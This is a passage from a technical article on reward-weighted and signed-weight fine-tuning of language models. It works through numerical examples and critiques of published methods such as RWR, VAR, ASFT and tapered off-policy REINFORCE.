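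Squashing is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Once a response is clearly better than c, a still higher score adds almost nothing to the reward, so the policy gains little from exploiting errors at the top of the reward model's range. Matrenok and colleagues go further and replace each score with its quantile among responses from the reference policy. Squashing also slows learning wherever the high scores are correct. As the policy improves, more of its responses reach the flat part of the curve, the variance of their squashed scores falls, and the theorem of Razin and colleagues applies. Razin and colleagues note that earlier proposals for transforming reward models did not examine this effect on optimisation.

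Per-prompt standardisation can undo the protection. If c stays at 0.5 and the policy improves until its responses score 5, 4, 3 and 2, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Dividing the centred values by the standard deviation gives about 0.96, 0.68, −0.02 and −1.62, so the updates are as large as they were before the scores levelled off.

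## Turning scores into positive loss weights

The simplest way to train on scores is to keep the SFT loss and multiply each response's term by a weight that rises with its score. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses the weight exp(r/β). It needs no sampling during training and hardly any change to SFT code. All its weights are positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero, whereas a negative weight would let it fall without limit. But a few high-scoring responses can take nearly all the weight, so that the rest of the data contributes almost nothing.

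### From the target distribution to a weighted loss

The loss comes from the forward KL, KL(π* || π_θ), and minimising that amounts to SFT on responses drawn from π*. Responses from a sampling policy μ can take their place if each one gets the weight π*/μ. Writing out π* gives

L(θ) = −E_{y∼μ}[(π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x)) · (exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)) · log π_θ(y|x)]

When the reference model generated the responses, the first factor equals 1 and the weight is exp(r/β)/Z. Training then doesn't use the reference model, because the responses already follow its distribution.

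When another model μ wrote the responses, leaving out the first factor, π_ref/μ, changes the target. Suppose μ gives D a probability of 0.7 and A, B and C 0.1 each. Weights of exp(r) alone then lead to a policy proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)), which produces D 19% of the time instead of 3%. Including π_ref/μ, which is 2.5 for A, B and C and 0.36 for D, restores π*, but the factor can be extremely noisy for long responses.

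With a finite sample, β determines only how the model divides probability among the sampled responses. Let w̄_i be response i's share of the total weight for its prompt. The loss −Σ w̄_i log π_θ(y_i|x) is smallest when π_θ(y_i|x) = w̄_i, so a sufficiently flexible model would put all its probability on the responses in the training set. The loss doesn't keep the policy near the reference on other responses, so developers rely on few epochs and a low learning rate for that.

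Peters and Schaal introduced RWR in 2007 for controlling robots. Each round of their method fits a new policy to the weighted actions of the previous one. If each fit is exact, every round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so the policy grows sharper, as it does under the repeated updates that Qu and colleagues analysed.

Advantage-weighted regression (Peng et al., 2019) uses exp((r − V(x))/β) instead, where V is a learned estimate of the average return. V(x) is the same for all complete responses to a prompt, so it changes only the prompt's weight relative to other prompts. If V is the prompt's mean score and β = 1, the weights of A to D average 1.74, while those of the near-tied responses scoring 0.02 to −0.01 average 1.00. At β = 0.5, the averages are 5.8 and 1.00. Prompts with widely spread scores therefore dominate the loss, unless the baseline is β log Z or the code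 normalises the weights within each prompt.

For a language model, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Sample n responses to each prompt from the reference policy. If another model wrote them, record their log-probabilities under both models.
2. Score every response and apply whatever transformation the scores need.
3. Subtract the prompt's highest score, divide by β and exponentiate. The subtraction cancels in step 5 and prevents numerical overflow.
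4. Multiply by π_ref/μ if the responses came from another model.
5. Divide each weight by the sum of the prompt's weights.
6. Check how many responses still carry weight, and raise β or cap the weights if too few do.
7. Minimise −Σ w̄_i log π_θ(y_i|x), treating the weights as constants.

### Filtering and best-of-n fine-tuning

Filtering replaces the exponential with a step function that gives weight 1 to responses scoring above a threshold t and 0 to the others. The target becomes the reference policy restricted to responses that pass, π_ref(y|x)/P(r > t). If the threshold in the example is the mean score of 0.5, the target gives A and B probability 0.5 each. Score differences above the threshold have no effect, so an absurdly high score gets no extra weight, but filtering also treats A and B as equally good.

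When a checker marks answers right or wrong, filtering becomes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model only on sampled answers that are correct. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) describes this as forward-KL optimisation weighted by the model's accuracy. The weighting arises because a prompt the model solves 90% of the time yields nine times as many correct answers as one it solves 10% of the time, so easy prompts are overrepresented in the training set. Keeping the same number of correct answers for each prompt, or dividing each prompt's loss by its number of correct answers, removes the effect.

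Best-of-n fine-tuning samples n responses and trains on the highest-scoring one. Within a group this is RWR with β close to zero, but over many groups the target is softer, since A is sometimes missing from the sample. With groups of four drawn from the reference, the best response is A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%, which is close to the RWR target at β = 1. If F(r) is the share of reference responses scoring at most r, and scores never tie, the weight of a response is

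n F(r)^(n−1) = n exp((n − 1) log F(r))

Best-of-n fine-tuning is therefore RWR with log F as the score and β = 1/(n − 1), so only the ranks of the responses matter. Discarding all but the best response wastes data. A developer who can estimate F could instead train on all the responses with these weights and reach the same target with nearly twice as much usable data.

### How many responses still count

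Effective sample size puts a number on "usable". For weights w_i it is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

This equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. The table shows it for one group of responses, A, B, C and D, along with each weighting's target average score and divergence from the reference.

| Weighting | A | B | C | D | ESS | Average score | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
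| Equal weights (SFT) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Filter at the mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| RWR, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| RWR, β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1.3 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| RWR, β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Best of 4, over many groups | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 0.59 |

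Filtering and RWR at β = 1 have almost the same target average score and effective sample size, but filtering moves the policy much further from the reference. This is because filtering removes C and D completely, while RWR still gives them some weight. With RWR at β = 0.1, the developer generates four responses, but training effectively uses only one of them.

For scores that follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, we can calculate the surviving fraction. The weights w = exp(r/β) have

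E[w] = exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)) and E[w²] = exp(2m/β + 2s²/β²)

and in a large sample

ESS/n ≈ E[w]²/E[w²] = exp(−s²/β²)

With s = 1, the formula gives an effective sample size of 37% of the responses at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and a fraction of about 10^−44 at β = 0.1. Since the effective sample size can't fall below one, the last figure means that the top response gets essentially all the weight. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 requires about twenty times as many samples to keep the same precision. The formula underestimates the effective sample size for small groups with bounded scores. In the example, where s² = 1.25, it gives 1.1 effective responses instead of 2.1. It is mainly useful for showing that the ratio s/β matters, so a β that worked with one reward model can fail with another whose scores are spread twice as widely.

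### The bias from normalising and clipping

Dividing by the prompt's own total weight, as in step 5, introduces a bias because the total comes from the same few responses as the weights. With one response per prompt, the weight is always 1 whatever the score, and RWR becomes plain SFT. In the example at β = 1, A's average share of the weight over all possible samples from the reference is 0.38 with two responses per prompt and 0.51 with four, compared with 0.64 in the true target. With n responses per prompt, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The bias is towards the sampling policy, so it makes training more conservative and doesn't favour any particular bad response.

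Clipping the weights at a cap c is the same as clipping the scores at β log c, so every response scoring above that level gets the same weight. If the weights in the example are exp(r)/Z, they are 2.58, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.13 before clipping. A cap of 2 changes the target distribution to 0.58, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.04 and raises the effective sample size from 2.1 to 2.3. More data won't remove this bias, because the cap changes the target.

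At small β, a cap turns RWR into filtering. With centred scores and β = 0.1, A's weight is about 3.3 million and B's is 148. A cap of 20, the value used in Direct Advantage Regression, lowers both to 20, while C gets 0.007 and D gets almost nothing. Every response more than 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3 above the mean gets the same weight of 20. A developer who reports training at β = 0.1 with a cap may in effect be training on everything above a threshold. That isn't necessarily worse, but β no longer describes the strength of the pull towards the reference.

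### Early comparisons on language models

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared filtering and RWR with conditional training, which puts the score in the prompt and weights every response equally. At test time, the user asks for a high score. The researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 100,000 responses from their SFT data and their reward model's training data. They standardised scores over the whole dataset, kept responses that scored above zero for filtering, and set β = 5 for RWR.

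People ranked the answers to 160 prompts for helpfulness, without judging truthfulness. Conditional training and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, were about equal at the top, followed by filtering, SFT and RWR. GPT-4 gave average scores of 7.06 to conditional training, 7.02 to PPO, 6.45 to SFT, 6.05 to filtering and 5.62 to RWR. RWR was last in both evaluations, but filtering did better than SFT only in the human ranking.

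RWR's poor result is weak evidence against the method, because β = 5 made the weights nearly equal. Most of the standardised scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights fell between 0.61 and 1.65. The formula for normally distributed scores gives an effective sample size of 96% of the dataset. Training was therefore close to plain SFT on a mix of good demonstrations and responses from preference pairs, and the rejected responses would have kept most of their weight. The SFT baseline trained on demonstrations alone. RWR may well have finished last because its data was worse and its weights were too even to compensate.

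In another early test, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), by Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, advantage-weighted regression also performed worse than the paper's proposed squared-error loss. Both results concern older models and particular settings of β, and neither rules out exponential weights in general.

### VAR and its estimate of Z

Variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR) is a more recent attempt to train with exponential weights. Du and colleagues published it in February 2025 and later expanded it as *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its derivation leads to the RWR loss, but VAR estimates Z in a new way.

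Ordinary RWR compares several responses to the same prompt. VAR needs only one response per prompt. It takes a small batch of B prompts with their responses and treats the responses to the other prompts as alternative answers to this one. The first version estimates Z and the weight of response i as

Ẑ(x_i) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β)

w_i = π_ref(y_i|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β) / Ẑ(x_i)

The factor π_ref(y_j|x_i) causes trouble because it is the probability of a whole response, which varies by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a batch has two prompts, the first with a 200-token response and the second with a 20-token response. Each token has probability one half, and all scores are equal. The responses' log-probabilities are then −139 and −14. Suppose also that pairing a response with the wrong prompt lowers its log-probability by 30. For the first prompt, the correct long response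 has log-probability −139 and the irrelevant short one has −44, so the correct response's weight is about e^−95, or 10^−41. For the second prompt, the correct short response has −14 and the irrelevant long one has −169, so the correct response's weight is 1 to more than sixty decimal places.

The difference in length has pushed the long answer's weight to 0 and the irrelevant answer's weight to 1. At β = 1, the long answer would need to score 95 points higher than the irrelevant one to reach a weight of one half. At β = 0.1, it would need to score only 9.5 points higher. Scores could therefore matter if β were very small, but the first version doesn't specify the value it used. When the responses are sampled from the reference model, the extra π_ref in the numerator also counts the reference twice, which makes the target proportional to π_ref² exp(r/β).

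The later version's formula drops π_ref from the numerator of the weight but keeps it in Ẑ, which is now also divided by B. In the same batch, with equal scores, the weights would be about 2 × 10^19 for the long response and 2.1 million for the short one. When a prompt's own response makes up nearly all of Ẑ, its score cancels and the weight is approximately B/π_ref(y_i|x_i), so the least likely responses get the largest weights. Elsewhere, that version still describes the weight as proportional to π_ref exp(r/β).

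These problems are inferred from the published formulas. Du and colleagues don't report the distribution of the weights, and their code may compute something else, such as probabilities averaged over tokens. Weights above 10^19 would probably wreck training, which suggests that the formula printed in the later version isn't exactly what they ran.

The ablations by Du and colleagues are consistent with the suspicion that the weights carry little information about scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, the benchmark average was 67.49 with B = 2, 68.28 with B = 4 and 68.42 with B = 8. Estimating Z from fresh reference samples for each prompt gave 68.32. These small differences could mean that the method is robust, as Du and colleagues conclude, but we would also expect them if the weighting made little difference. They also report that the variance of Ẑ falls as B grows and is lower than with fresh samples,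 but this doesn't show that Ẑ is accurate. A sum of whole-response probabilities is always close to zero, so it varies little even though it is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### What VAR achieved

Du and colleagues first trained on OffsetBias, a preference dataset of 8,500 examples designed to counter biases in reward models, such as a preference for longer responses. They had found that in the usual helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model often scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. They then had the trained models answer prompts from four helpfulness and harmlessness test sets. The table gives the reward model's average scores for these answers.

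| Model | Untrained | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 25.88 | 45.66 | 57.44 | 62.98 | 65.84 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.33 | 58.42 | 61.51 | 69.00 | 68.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.68 | 59.48 | 62.06 | 68.04 | 68.32 |
| Llama2-13B | 29.59 | 51.61 | 60.56 | 59.24 | 64.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.06 | 55.93 | 59.00 | 58.68 | 61.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.36 | 56.41 | 65.73 | 59.86 | 66.69 |
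| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.96 | 63.17 | 67.24 | 57.98 | 68.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.17 | 65.35 | 67.98 | 61.77 | 67.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.55 | 57.03 | 66.94 | 67.97 | 69.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (4-bit) | 37.27 | 34.02 | 48.73 | 30.61 | 52.45 |

VAR beat DPO in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but the same reward model set VAR's training weights and graded the results, while DPO used only the preference labels. The reward model can also score a poor answer above a correct one. In an example from the first version, the question was how to find out how much gas a car can hold. The model trained with SFT and then DPO wrote a rambling answer about vans and gas regulations and scored 60.75, while the short, correct answers from SFT alone and from SFT followed by VAR scored 31.36 and 31.69. Du and colleagues conclude that the reward model favours longer answers.

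GPT-4o's judgments provide a more independent check. When Du and colleagues started from Llama models that had already gone through RLHF, VAR's answers beat the dataset's chosen answers 62%, 74% and 71% of the time at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 29%, 66% and 49% for DPO. Both methods used learning rates of 10^−5 or 5 × 10^−6, which are ordinary for SFT but high for DPO, where developers commonly use 10^−6 or below. That may explain why DPO's validation scores began to fall early in training and why the 32-billion-parameter model was worse than it was before DPO.

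The comparison with GRPO has similar problems. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 68.23 and took 2 hours 54 minutes per epoch, while VAR scored 67.25 and took 42 minutes. On Llama3.2-3B, GRPO after SFT scored 60.34, below VAR without SFT at 61.51. But GRPO was also far below the 69.00 that DPO reached after SFT on the same model, so it was probably poorly tuned. The comparison lists the same untrained scores for Llama3.2-3B as the main results do for Qwen2.5-0.5B, presumably a copying error. VAR's speed advantage is plausible because it generates nothing during training, though it does its reward scoring beforehand.

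For general benchmarks, Du and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection with four responses per prompt from different models. They kept the response with the highest average GPT-4 rating for VAR, and paired the best with the worst for DPO. A-LoL, the third method, is an offline policy gradient with clipped ratios. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | DPO | A-LoL | VAR |
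|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.13 | 68.64 | 68.62 | 69.11 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 86.13 | 74.53 | 64.97 | 74.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.63 | 33.54 | 54.88 | 68.90 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 29.30 | 53.06 | 61.14 | 61.35 |
| Average of the four | 61.80 | 57.44 | 62.40 | 68.42 |

VAR's gain of 6.6 points over the untrained model comes entirely from BBH, where every method gained at least 23 points. A jump that large from 10,000 general examples may mostly reflect learning the expected answer format. On the other three benchmarks, VAR averaged 70.8, below the untrained model's 72.6, because its arithmetic score fell 12 points. About four fifths of its lead over DPO comes from programming, where DPO's score collapsed. On Llama2-7B, a much weaker model, the untrained model averaged 13.79, DPO 20.86, A-LoL 22.71 and VAR 24.20. In two tests of conversation, VAR scored slightly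 below DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.26% against 8.73% after correction for length) and above it on Arena-Hard (10.8% against 8.6%).

Comparing VAR with plain SFT on the same 10,000 responses would show what the weights contribute. Du and colleagues write that they selected those responses for SFT as well, but neither version of the paper gives SFT's benchmark scores. The later version lists SFT only in a table of compute use, where SFT takes 28 minutes per epoch and VAR takes 37. Choosing the best of four responses is already a strong filter, so VAR's results could come from the filter alone. If its weights do collapse to 0 and 1, VAR would be SFT on a subset of the data that favours short and likely responses. VAR's results are good evidence that training on well-chosen responses can compete with a badly tuned DPO run, but weak evidence that exponential weights help.

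### SFT on filtered data as a lower bound

There is a theoretical reason why SFT on filtered data works as well as it does. For a reward R that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, write the policy's success rate as an average over the reference policy and apply the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the ratio u = π_θ/π_ref:

E_{y∼π_θ}[R] = E_{y∼π_ref}[R · π_θ/π_ref] ≥ E_{y∼π_ref}[R (1 + log(π_θ/π_ref))]

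On the right-hand side, only the log-probability of the correct answers depends on θ, so minimising the SFT loss on filtered data raises a lower bound on the success rate. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) omits the bound's constant terms. That version holds trivially, because its right-hand side is never positive and a success rate is never negative.

Suppose only A is correct and the reference produces it 25% of the time. At the start, the bound equals the true success rate of 0.25. When the policy produces A half the time, the bound is 0.42, and when it always produces A, the bound is only 0.60. The same argument works with exp(r/β) in place of R, so RWR raises a lower bound on the average of exp(r/β) rather than on the average score. Rare high scores dominate the average of exp(r/β).

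To tighten the bound, we can apply the inequality to π_θ/q instead, where q is any distribution that stays close to the current policy. This gives

E_{y∼π_θ}[R] ≥ E_{y∼π_ref}[R · (q/π_ref) · (1 + log(π_θ/q))]

which is SFT on correct answers with weights q/π_ref. If q gives A a probability of 0.5, the bound for a policy that always produces A rises from 0.60 to 0.85. emmyqin, in *Importance Weighted Supervised Fine Tuning (iw-SFT)*, a code release for a method built on this idea, describes the resulting bound as much tighter than that of SFT alone. Taken to its limit, with q equal to the current policy at every step, the gradient becomes E_{π_ref}[R (π_θ/π_ref) ∇log π_θ]. That is exactly the policy gradient, estimated from reference samples. A tighter bound therefore brings back the noisy ratios that weighted SFT had avoided.

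Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), another 2025 method, weights each demonstration by the model's current probability of producing it. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, DFT raises probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Zhu and colleagues show that this weighting corresponds to a particular choice of q, and they prove that the bound is tighter than that of SFT whenever the model assigns different probabilities to different demonstrations. They also identify a feedback loop in which likely demonstrations get more weight and become likelier still, while unlikely ones have little influence on training. A demonstration with probability 0.5 gets 500 times the weight of one with probability 0.001. As this continues, the effective sample size falls.

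Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), adds a penalty of 0.05 times KL(π_ref || π_θ), computed at each token. They tested it on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
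| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
| SFT with the penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

Combining DFT with the penalty seems to matter, because the penalty didn't help SFT, and DFT without it damaged medical performance with 10,000 examples. However, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT on mathematics with 30,000 examples, and more data helped DFT but hurt ASFT on medical questions. The theory's tighter bound estimates the success rate more accurately at the current policy, but optimizing it doesn't guarantee a better final policy. ASFT's penalty also loosens the bound somewhat in return for stability.

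A third group of methods changes the weights of whole prompts. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the model tries each problem twice before training on an expert solution to it. The weight is 1 − p, where p is the success rate over the two tries, so it is 1, 0.5 or 0. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead weights a prompt by p. The policy gradient combines the two factors into p(1 − p), which includes p because the model has to find a correct answer before it can learn from it. An expert solution removes that requirement, which leaves only 1 − p.

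Wen and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems with worked solutions from a much larger model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on the MATH-500 test before training, 52.2% after SFT, 57.4% with their weights and 59.4% with GRPO, which used eight attempts per problem. On graduate-level science questions it scored 25.8%, 17.2%, 26.3% and 28.8%, in the same order. At this size the weighting mainly prevented the damage that SFT did, since it improved on the untrained model by about one percentage point or less. Wen and colleagues prove that the weighted gradients have a smaller second moment than those of SFT, but this doesn't explain the result, because multiplying any gradient by a number below one makes it smaller. A control run that gave every problem the average weight would separate the benefit of choosing the right problems from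 that of training less.

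## Using low-scoring responses: signed weights

Positive weights make a bad response less likely only by making other responses more likely. In the running example at β = 1, weighted SFT gives D a weight of 0.13, so D's term in the loss raises its logit by 0.024 in the first step. Because probabilities must sum to one, the terms for A, B and C lower D's logit by 0.242, for a net drop of 0.22. If D is the only one of the four in a minibatch, that step makes D more likely.

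Filtering removes D's own term from the loss, but it also discards the information that D is worse than C. With weights of 1.5 on A, 0.5 on B and zero on C and D, the first step lowers C and D by the same 0.125. An equally likely response that was never sampled or scored would fall by the same amount. Lowering D more than C requires negative weights.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Negative weights arise naturally from maximising the average score. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the average is

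∇_θ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x,y) = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x,y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)]

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates this by sampling responses from the policy and weighting each one's gradient by its score. Subtracting a baseline b from every score changes the expectation by

−b E_{y∼π_θ}[∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)] = −b Σ_y ∇_θ π_θ(y|x) = −b ∇_θ 1 = 0

so the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that b doesn't depend on the response it is subtracted from. The transformed scores of A, B, C and D now serve as their loss weights: 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 with the mean score as the baseline, 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 in leave-one-out REINFORCE, and 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in GRPO.

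The first equality in this derivation holds only if the responses come from the current policy. If they come from a different sampling policy μ, the average of ∇log π_θ over them is −∇KL(μ || π_θ) instead of zero, which is the direction that makes the policy more like μ. The baseline therefore becomes part of the objective. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that, with stored data, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from μ and a negative one pulls it towards μ.

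### Why stored failures are dangerous

The loss for one response is −w log π_θ(y|x). When w is negative, the loss falls without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, so there is no minimum for the optimiser to reach.

We can follow this exactly in the example. Suppose the data contain A to D once each, with the weights 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the model has one adjustable logit per response. Because the weights sum to zero, each logit moves at a constant rate of a quarter of its weight. Let t be the learning rate times the number of passes over the data. After time t the policy is

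π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/4)

which is the target distribution with β = 4/t. At t = 4 the policy is exactly π* for β = 1. At t = 8 it has reached the target for β = 0.5, and at t = 40, the target for β = 0.1, where D's probability is about 10^−13. The loss keeps falling at a constant rate throughout. Stopping early therefore does the work of the reference penalty here, and a developer who trains for longer is choosing a smaller β, perhaps without realising it.

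When the policy generates its own responses, the push against a low-scoring response weakens as that response becomes less likely. The expected push on a logit is π(y) times the difference between the response's score and the policy's average score. For D, it starts at −0.375, the same as with stored data, but shrinks to −0.08 at π*, where the stored-data push is still −0.375. Once D's probability is one in a thousand, only about one in 250 groups of four responses contains it. Without a reference penalty, D's probability still falls towards zero, but ever more slowly, and almost none of the updates go towards lowering it.

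A real network shares parameters between responses, so driving the probabilities of a few responses towards zero damages others. Le Roux and colleagues showed this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They generated 16 solutions per training problem, scored them +1 or −1, and trained for a single pass without a baseline or a reference penalty. Accuracy under plain REINFORCE rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. They attribute the collapse to the negative part of the loss, which has no lower bound.

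Weights that sum to zero don't guarantee balance either. *ASymPO* (2026) examines asynchronous training, in which the model that generates responses lags behind the model being trained. It attributes instability to good and bad responses having different log-probabilities under the model being trained. Suppose each token of a good response has probability 0.82 and each token of a bad one has 0.37. Weights of +1 and −1 then move the logits of those tokens by 0.18 and −0.63, so the bad response has more than three times the effect per token.

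### Lowering the baseline

The simplest remedy is to subtract a smaller baseline from the reward. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the weight r − V, where r is the reward and V is a tunable baseline. Setting V below the mean reward gives good responses more influence and bad ones less. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits the resulting loss into the ordinary REINFORCE loss plus a term that imitates all the stored responses, both good and bad. If V is δ below the mean reward, this term is δ times the SFT loss.

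In the example, the imitation term has to be large before it stops the collapse:

| Baseline | Weights of A, B, C, D | Policy after unlimited training on stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the mean) | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | none: the loss has no minimum |
| 0 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | none: the loss has no minimum |
| −1 (the lowest score) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 |
| −2.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.13 |

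The loss has a minimum only when the baseline is at or below the lowest score. No weight is then negative, and the method is weighted SFT with linear rather than exponential weights. Le Roux and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. A moderately lower baseline can still help a training run of ordinary length, because it slows the drift. In the off-policy comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 and 5.4 higher on GSM8K, but 4.5 lower on AMC 2023 and 4.3 lower on AIME 2025, two competition sets with few problems.

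Adding the reference penalty to each score removes the problem. The weight becomes r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) minus the group's mean of the same quantity. As D grows less likely, its penalised score rises. With β = 1, the score reaches 4.5 when D's probability is 0.001, so the update pushes that probability back up. At π* all four responses have a penalised score of 1.05, so every weight is zero and training stops. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) consider a broad class of updates on stored responses. They prove that training can stop at π* only if the update has this form or corrects each whole response by its importance ratio, which is very noisy for long responses.

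They also find that a lower baseline helps when the penalty is already in place. With the plain mean as the baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover the responses of every policy the model could represent. With a slightly lower baseline, the learned policy provably does about as well as any policy the data cover. The imitation term makes this possible by discouraging responses about which the data contain no information.

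### Tapering the negative weights

Le Roux and colleagues instead make the negative weights fade. Their method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), treats good and bad responses differently:

- A response with a positive weight keeps its full weight, as in SFT, however unlikely it is under the current policy.
- A response with a negative weight has that weight multiplied by π_θ/μ, capped at 1.

When D's probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.025, its weight has shrunk from −1.5 to −0.15. Stored failures thus lose influence as fast as fresh sampling would have stopped producing them. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is then bounded, and that any floor above zero on the multiplier makes it unbounded again. Their result also shows that simply giving every failure a tenth of its weight delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

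On GSM8K, TOPR reached higher accuracy than PPO, DPO and plain REINFORCE. It also clearly beat training on the correct solutions alone, mainly because of gains on problems the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

In the four-response example, the tapered loss with centred scores and SFT on A and B alone both finish at 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so where training ends can't explain that gain. The paths differ, because the first tapered step lowers D three times as fast as positive weights alone do. In a real model, training on negative examples can also affect similar responses outside the dataset, and an improvement on test problems probably depends on that.

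Once tapering made failures safe, the best results came from giving them most of the weight. For rewards of ±1, a share p of correct solutions and a baseline c, the correct solutions' share of the total weight is

p̃ = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline c on two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one 10% correct and the other 50% correct. On both, accuracy peaked when p̃ was between 10% and 20%. The usual baseline, the mean reward, always gives a p̃ of 50%, which is far above that range. Reaching 15% on the half-correct dataset requires a c of 0.7, which gives correct solutions a weight of +0.3 and incorrect ones −1.7. Arnal and colleagues lowered the baseline instead, but their loss had no taper. How much weight failures should get seems to depend on what limits their effect.

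### Positive and negative mass

The FADE study by Decugis and colleagues at Meta compares some thirty weighting formulas on fresh or nearly fresh samples. It assumes that a checker marks each response right or wrong. If p is the policy's success rate on a prompt, q = 1 − p, a success has weight w_S and a failure has weight −w_F, then the update is

m_S ∇̄_S − m_F ∇̄_F, where m_S = p w_S and m_F = q w_F

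Here ∇̄_S and ∇̄_F are the average gradients of the log-probability over successes and failures. The positive mass m_S measures how strongly the update reinforces successes, and the negative mass m_F measures how strongly it suppresses failures. The last two columns of the table below give m_S and m_F for groups of eight.

| Method | m_S | m_F | One of eight correct | Seven of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
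| GRPO | √(pq) | √(pq) | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | pq | pq | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| REINFORCE | p | q | 0.13, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.13 |
| Failures doubled | pq | 2pq | 0.11, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Power weighting, α = 2 | pq² | pq² | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The formulas differ in how they balance the masses, which prompts they give the most mass, and their overall size. Power weighting multiplies Dr. GRPO's weights by q^(α−1), which favours hard prompts. The REINFORCE row assumes rewards of +1 and −1, which *AGPO* (2026) also uses. Decugis and colleagues state rewards of 1 and 0, under which a failure has no weight and m_F is zero. It isn't clear which version they trained, and this matters because failures on hard prompts dominate the +1/−1 version.

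They argue that reinforcing successes too strongly destroys variety. Their measure of variety is the entropy H, the average of −log π over the policy's own outputs. For a learning rate η and weights W, they derive a change per step of

ΔH ≈ η [(m_S − m_F) H − Cov(W, log π_θ)]

The covariance term is well established, and it means that entropy falls when the outputs that gain weight are already the likely ones. The first term, the drift, is new and wrong. With the printed sign, excess positive mass would raise entropy, which contradicts the paper's claim that it speeds up the collapse. Changing the sign wouldn't fix the term, because the formula gives a nonzero drift even when every response gets the same weight and the expected on-policy gradient is zero. The error comes from an approximation that keeps the average weight, which should cancel.

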